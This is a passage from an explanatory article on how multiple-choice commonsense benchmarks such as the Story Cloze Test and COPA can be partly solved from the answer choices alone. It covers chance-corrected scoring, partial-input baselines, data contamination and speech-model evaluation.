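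Rejecting the optometrist's sneakers takes common sense, but a reader who rejects them without the story would give the same answer whatever the story was. Such an answer is weak evidence of the story understanding that the Story Cloze Test's makers wanted to measure. Rejecting a choice this way is better evidence on PIQA, where recognising that a solution couldn't work is closer to the purpose of the test.

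### Success without the context doesn't show that a model ignores it

Even when a test is full of cues, a model may still use the context if it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, examined this in natural language inference, where a program reads a premise and a second sentence, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). On SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, RoBERTa scored 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

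Srikanth and Rudinger chose items that a program could answer without the premise, or by using only the words and short phrases in the premise and hypothesis. They then rewrote each premise to change the right answer and kept the hypothesis the same. For example, one hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. It is false under the original premise, which puts her in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

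RoBERTa had trained on the original data, including its cues, and the researchers did not retrain it. On the 300 rewritten SNLI items, it averaged about 73%, where random guessing would score 33%. Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the right answer changed from neutral to entailment. The researchers' statement that accuracy was consistently above 70% is therefore not quite right.

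They also rewrote 300 items from a related task, in which a program decides whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one item, the new fact is that blackout curtains cover the windows at a concert. This makes the original hypothesis, that the concert is at night, less likely, and the rewritten hypothesis, that it is during the day, more likely. RoBERTa scored about 75% on the rewritten items, where chance is 50%.

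The model therefore used the context on most of the items where the cues pointed the wrong way. Some of its remaining errors may come from the cues, and some from unclear items, since the two researchers did not always agree on the new answers. They call success without the context an "agnostic warning sign", because it shows that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is. RoBERTa's results on COPA are consistent with this, since it kept most of its accuracy after training on mirrored items, where cues in the alternatives were useless.

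In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) reached a more mixed conclusion from ten datasets. They replaced one part of each item, such as the premise, with the same part of a random other item. Two unrelated sentences should nearly always be labelled neutral, so a model that had answered entailment or contradiction should change its answer. How often models did so depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples, GPT-3 became more accurate on ordinary items but less sensitive to the swap, so a model's score can rise while it pays less attention to the context.

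Elazar and colleagues swapped the context instead of deleting it because a model trained on complete items may behave strangely when part of the input is missing. The same concern applies to the choices-only scores of models that normally see a context. But swapping the context would not transfer directly to the Story Cloze Test, which has no neutral answer. If Karen's endings were paired with a story about someone's car, neither would be right, and a model that had read the story carefully might still pick the ending about friendship. A mirrored story is a better check because it has a definite answer.

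Chandak and colleagues accept that a model given the question may not use the shortcuts they found. They cite *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024), which compared models' answers with and without the question on items designed to expose reliance on the choices.

### A score at chance doesn't show that a test is free of shortcuts

A program's failure on partial input also doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets that are trivial to solve from the full items but that a program can't solve from only part of each item. For the simplest, they copied every SNLI item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis is identical in all three copies, so a program that sees only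 the hypothesis can do no better than chance, while one that also sees the premise can read the answer there.

Looking at the premise alone would expose that trick, so they designed another that neither half reveals. They added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis, and the combination determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
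| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. A program given both code words can score 100% by memorising nine combinations, without understanding either sentence.

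Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI data. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. When they added only the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had got wrong. With the whole premise, it scored 88.3%.

In one item, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added noun is "camera". BERT predicted entailment without the noun but correctly predicted contradiction with it. In the most similar training items, children were smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues consider the extra word useless to a person and treat the pattern as an accident of the data. That is debatable, because people tend to smile for cameras, so a person could reasonably guess that the boy wasn't crying. But the word doesn't establish what this boy was doing, and a model that relied on it would be wrong about a boy who cried while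 someone filmed him.

Matching "toe" with "hammer" in COPA would be a shortcut of the same kind.

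## How to read a score on a test that can be partly solved without the story

A score of 72.5% on a two-choice test can look like knowledge of nearly three quarters of the answers, but a coin would get half of them right. If a solver knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a=k+\tfrac12(1-k)$, so

$$k=2a-1.$$

With $m$ choices, the same reasoning gives $k=(a-1/m)/(1-1/m)$. The table converts the main choices-only scores for the two tests.

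| Solver without the context | Test | Accuracy | Answers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' annotator, on 100 pairs | SCT-v1.0 | 78% | 56% |
| Cai and colleagues' neural network | SCT-v1.0 | 72.5% | 45% |
| Sharma and colleagues' classifier | SCT-v1.5 | 64.4% | 29% |
| Kavumba and colleagues' RoBERTa | COPA | 59.6% | 19% |

Sharma and colleagues called their 64.4% "still high" for a model that doesn't use the story, and said that the new endings must contain hidden patterns. Their classifier had scored 71.5% on the old endings. These scores convert to 28.8% and 43%, so the rewriting removed about a third of what the classifier could identify.

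The conversion assumes that a solver either knows an answer or has no idea, which is true of few solvers. Someone who was 72.5% sure of every answer, and was right that often, would also get a $k$ of 45% without knowing any answer for certain. Cues can also mislead. If they point to the wrong choice in a share $w$ of the items, the accuracy becomes $k+\tfrac12(1-k-w)$, and $2a-1$ equals $k-w$ instead of $k$. RoBERTa without the premises was probably misled on some COPA questions, since it got only 35% of the Hard ones right. If the alternatives misled it on 10% of all the questions, it would have identified 29% of the answers, not 19%. The conversion is therefore better for comparing tests than for counting the answers a solver identified.

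### Progress depends on the baseline

The choice of baseline also changes how large an improvement looks. If a system scores $a$ and the baseline is $b$, the system has covered

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. Chaturvedi, Peng and Roth's system, the best on SCT-v1.0 in early 2018, scored 77.6%. Measured from chance, it had covered 55% of the distance. Measured from the 72.5% that Cai and colleagues' network got from the endings alone, it had covered only 19%.

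The 19% is a reporting convention that usefully corrects a claim of progress in understanding stories, but it doesn't show how the system found its answers. One system might use the endings wherever they give the answer away and need the story only for the remaining 5.1 points. Another might ignore the endings' style, work out 55% of the answers from the story and guess the rest. Both would score 77.6% and get the same 19%.

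The two scores limit how many of the 1,871 test items the system got right and the endings-only network got wrong. The number is at least 95 or so and at most 515, which is every item the network missed. Narrowing this range would require comparing their answers item by item.

The figure also changes when someone builds a better choices-only model. Cui and colleagues' BERT later scored 80.6% from the endings alone and 90.1% with the story:

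| System with the story | Accuracy | From chance | From 72.5% | From 80.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi, Peng and Roth | 77.6% | 55% | 19% | −15% |
| BERT, Cui and colleagues | 90.1% | 80% | 64% | 49% |

The older system drops to −15% even though its answers have not changed. It is fairer to compare each model with itself, trained and prompted in the same way but without the context. BERT then gets 49% on SCT-v1.0 and 42% on SCT-v1.5, where it scored 69.1% without the story and 82.0% with it.

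### Better ways to report a score

**Publishing the choices-only score beside the full one** takes little extra work because it needs no new items. Chizhov and colleagues released a software package, BenCheck, that runs this comparison and other checks. They also recommend looking at individual answers. Their ten models answered an average of 19% of HellaSwag items correctly only with the context and 4% only without it. The 15-point difference in accuracy doesn't show how often the context did harm.

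If a choices-only model is weak, or does badly because of its prompt, the context will look more important than it is. Sharma and colleagues asked researchers to report scores on both SCT-v1.0 and SCT-v1.5, and suggested that future competitions be completely blind so that entrants couldn't deliberately exploit a particular bias.

**Scoring the Hard questions separately** also works on an existing test. Kavumba and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 87.7% on all of COPA and 85.3% on the Hard questions. But many Hard questions contain cues that favour the wrong alternative, so a Hard score is not what the model would get on a test without cues. The labels also come from one family of models, and different questions may be easy for another. Because there are only 310 Hard questions, compared with 500 in the full test, the margin of error around a score near 85% grows from about three points to four.

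**Giving credit only when both mirrored items are right** is stricter. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which a solver gets both items right, and $q$ the share in which it gets exactly one. Ordinary accuracy is

$$a=p+\tfrac12q,$$

so the pair score $p$ lies somewhere between $2a-1$ and $a$. An accuracy of 90% could mean a pair score of anything from 80% to 90%.

A solver that always follows a fixed preference between the choices has an ordinary accuracy of 50% but a pair score of zero. If it uses the context in a share $k$ of the pairs and follows its preference in the others, its pair score is exactly $k$, with no correction for guessing. (Coin-tossing is different, since it gets both items right a quarter of the time.)

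The drawback is that someone has to write a mirrored item for every question. Balanced COPA has them only for the 500 development questions, and the Story Cloze Test would need a second four-sentence story for every pair of endings. Flawed items also lower the score more under the stricter rule, because one wrong answer fails the whole pair. If people answer 97% of single items correctly, they could get as few as 94% of the pairs.

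**Asking for a written answer**, as Chandak and colleagues recommend, removes the choices. Because a second model marks the answer against a reference, each question must be specific enough to have only one correct answer. When the researchers kept only such questions from two tests of academic knowledge, they dropped more than half, and the rest were skewed towards science and mathematics.

Stories rarely meet that condition. In one Story Cloze item, Ramona is unhappy in her job and her employer refuses her a raise. She searches the job advertisements and sets up an interview. In the right ending, she gets the new job at a higher salary. A model might write that the interview went badly and she kept looking, which is a good ending but contradicts the reference. Chandak and colleagues suggest supplying several reference answers where more than one is correct, but nobody could list every sensible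 ending to Ramona's story.

A judge could instead decide whether an ending makes sense without comparing it to a reference, but that is less reliable. On difficult mathematics problems, the large model DeepSeek v3's agreement with the correct marking was 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions with answers in ordinary language, more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted. Judging whether a story ending makes sense may be easier than judging whether a proof is right, but these experiments didn't include stories.

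Another possibility is to show a model each ending separately and give credit only if it accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one. This suits the Story Cloze Test because raters checked its items in much the same way in 2016. A model could no longer get credit just for choosing the less bad ending. It could still use cues in the wording, though, for example by rejecting an ending because it contains "hated".

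### Where the tests are still in use

COPA has gone from difficult to nearly solved. Roemmele and Gordon put the best score at almost 85% in 2019, when COPA became part of SuperGLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports 94.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 99.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have long since replaced both. Since even an old model misses only about one question in 100, COPA is of little use for ranking the best current models.

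Developers of small models still find COPA useful. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) kept it as one of five tests because scores differed by at least two points between training methods and their order was plausible given how well the models predicted text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tracked three-billion-parameter models as they trained on more text. The COPA score rose from 76% to 78% with ordinary training, and from 75% to 81% with an extra first stage on synthetic data.

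The baseline and the number of questions both matter a lot for the smallest models. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared six ways of training models with 60 million parameters, and their COPA scores ranged from 53% to 61%. The table lists chance as 50%, but GPT-2 scored about 56% on COPA's development questions without any premises, so most of these results are no better than a small model might get from the alternatives alone. The standard errors are about five points, which corresponds to a set of only 100 questions, so the eight-point spread among the six methods could easily be luck. The three-billion-parameter models score well above both baselines, so they must have used the premises somehow.

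XCOPA and XStoryCloze, the translated versions, remain common in work on multilingual models. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) used them to compare ways of splitting Southeast Asian languages into tokens. In *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025), the best model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 67.3% on XCOPA and 68.5% on XStoryCloze, so models of that size have plenty of room to improve. Training on translated text raised XStoryCloze accuracy from 53% to 64% in languages with little available text. After correcting for guessing between two choices, the share of answers identified rose from 6% to 28%.

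Researchers score XStoryCloze in different ways. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) gave its models five worked examples in English or Swahili and added up the log probabilities of each ending's tokens. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* gave no examples, averaged the log probabilities instead, and listed 50% as the baseline. Scores from the two methods aren't directly comparable, and neither are the choices-only baselines that should go with them.

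The usual XStoryCloze evaluation set has 1,511 stories, and *When Languages Disagree* (2026) lists another part with 360. The total is 1,871, the size of each half of SCT-v1.0, so the translated items probably come from the 2016 test, with its old endings. Translation may blur a cue such as a repeated name, but it should preserve a negation or an unhappy tone. Testing a model on the endings alone in each language would show how much of the shortcut remains.

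### Listening to the stories

The Story Cloze Test has also become a standard test for models that learn from recorded speech. The model hears a four-sentence story with each ending and picks the version it finds more probable. Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, used two versions. One keeps the original wrong endings, and the other replaces each with the right ending of a different story, chosen at random. Their comparison includes these results:

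| Model | Original wrong ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| GSLM, 2021 | 53.3% | 66.6% |
| Moshi, trained only on speech | 56.9% | 80.9% |
| Align-SLM, also trained on text | 61.1% | 86.8% |
| GSLM2, trained only on speech | 63.2% | 90.5% |

In the random-ending version, every wrong ending is the right ending to another story, so it has none of the cues that come from writing an ending to be wrong. Without the story, nothing distinguishes the two endings, and the expected score is 50%. But a model can reject a random ending because it changes the subject, without following what happened in the story. GSLM2's 90.5% on this version is good evidence that it can connect an ending to a topic. Its score drops to 63.2% when the wrong ending is on the right topic.

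That 63.2% is below the 72.5% that Cai and colleagues' network got from written endings alone, but this doesn't show that the speech model, GSLM2, failed to use the stories, because the network had trained on labelled pairs and GSLM2 had not. GPT-3, which hadn't either, scored at most 52% without the story. If GSLM2 would also score close to chance on the spoken endings alone, most of its advantage over chance comes from the story. Higuchi and colleagues give only the 50% baseline, so this is a guess that could be checked by running GSLM2 without the stories.

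Sound quality also affects the scores. *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) reports noticeable artefacts in the public recordings, which were made with speech-synthesis software. When the researchers made better recordings of the same sentences, their baseline model's accuracy rose from 78.4% to 87.5% with random endings, but only from 58.0% to 59.1% with the original ones. Poor audio had evidently made it difficult for the model to match topics, but better audio helped little with the harder task.

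Higuchi and colleagues also had models generate their own continuations of a recording, which a language model then rated. The speech model, GSLM2, averaged 3.05, compared with 2.87 for a text model trained on transcripts of the same 60,000 hours of speech. Yet the text model was better at rejecting random endings (89.2% versus 84.5%). Models can therefore rank differently on choosing an ending and producing one, although the ratings may simply reflect features of the speech model's phrasing.

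### What near-perfect scores leave open

Claude 3 Opus's 99.1% on COPA is far too high to come from the cues anyone has found in the alternatives, and far above the 65% or so that early programs got by counting word pairs. The score is strong evidence that the model can connect simple everyday causes and effects when choosing between two candidates. It doesn't show how the model makes the connection, and a close association between the premise and the right alternative may often be enough to identify the answer.

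A high COPA score also doesn't show how far a model's common sense extends. *BrainBench* (2026), a newer test of common sense, was still difficult for models released well after Claude 3. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and four Claude models scored between 74.3% and 80.3%. Newer models may do better, but the results show that solving COPA is not the same as having reliable common sense.

A high score could also come from memory, since COPA's questions and answers have been online for years. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* tried to rule this out with new questions based on BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. Claude 3 Opus scored 69.2% on the harder set. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to the material being new, and concluded that models mostly retrieve causal knowledge instead of reasoning their way to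 it.

Their results for two other causal tests make that conclusion doubtful:

| Test | Source of the questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | People, by 2011 | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | Text published by 2020 | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT, more recent | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| New questions, harder set | News from 2024 | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Both models scored higher on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, which suggests that freshness was not the main obstacle. The researchers suspected that CausalNet resembles ChatGPT's own training data, which might explain part of this. Unlike COPA's questions, the new ones come with a background passage, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, including false causes designed to mislead. A lower score on them could mean that the models had memorised COPA answers, that the new questions are harder, or that some of them are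 faulty.

Seeing a test item in training doesn't always help a model answer it. *Data Contamination* (2022) mixed labelled test items into the training text of a BERT-style model, then compared its accuracy on those items with its accuracy on unseen ones. The model exploited some of what it had seen, and how much depended on its size and on how often each item appeared. But it could also memorise an item's label without using it later.

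Developers can look for such effects by comparing scores on a whole test with scores on the items that don't overlap with the training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, did this for many tests and mostly found differences close to zero. The researchers acknowledged that this isn't conclusive, because the remaining items might be easier, which would hide the benefit of memory, but they thought this was unlikely across so many tests. Some of the overlaps they found also didn't contain the answers. A COPA premise on a web page would help a model choose the right alternative only if the page included that alternative too.

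A choices-only test can't distinguish memorisation from the use of cues in the answer choices, because a model that has memorised a COPA item may recall the right answer from the two alternatives alone. A low score wouldn't fully exclude memorisation either, because the model might need the premise to recall the item. New mirrored premises, kept private until the test, would be more informative, because a model that relied on its memory of the old answer would tend to repeat it and be wrong. The mirrored premises that Kavumba and colleagues published in 2019 are no longer ideal, since a current model may have seen them too.

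Some of this reuse may be deliberate. *When Languages Disagree* trained models to judge answers in several languages, and its table lists 1,510 XStoryCloze stories for training and 360 for testing. The standard evaluation set has 1,511 stories, so the researchers may have swapped the usual roles of the two sets. That is harmless to their own results if they tested only on the other 360 stories. But if anyone later ran the standard evaluation on such a model, it would be tested on stories whose right endings were in its training data.
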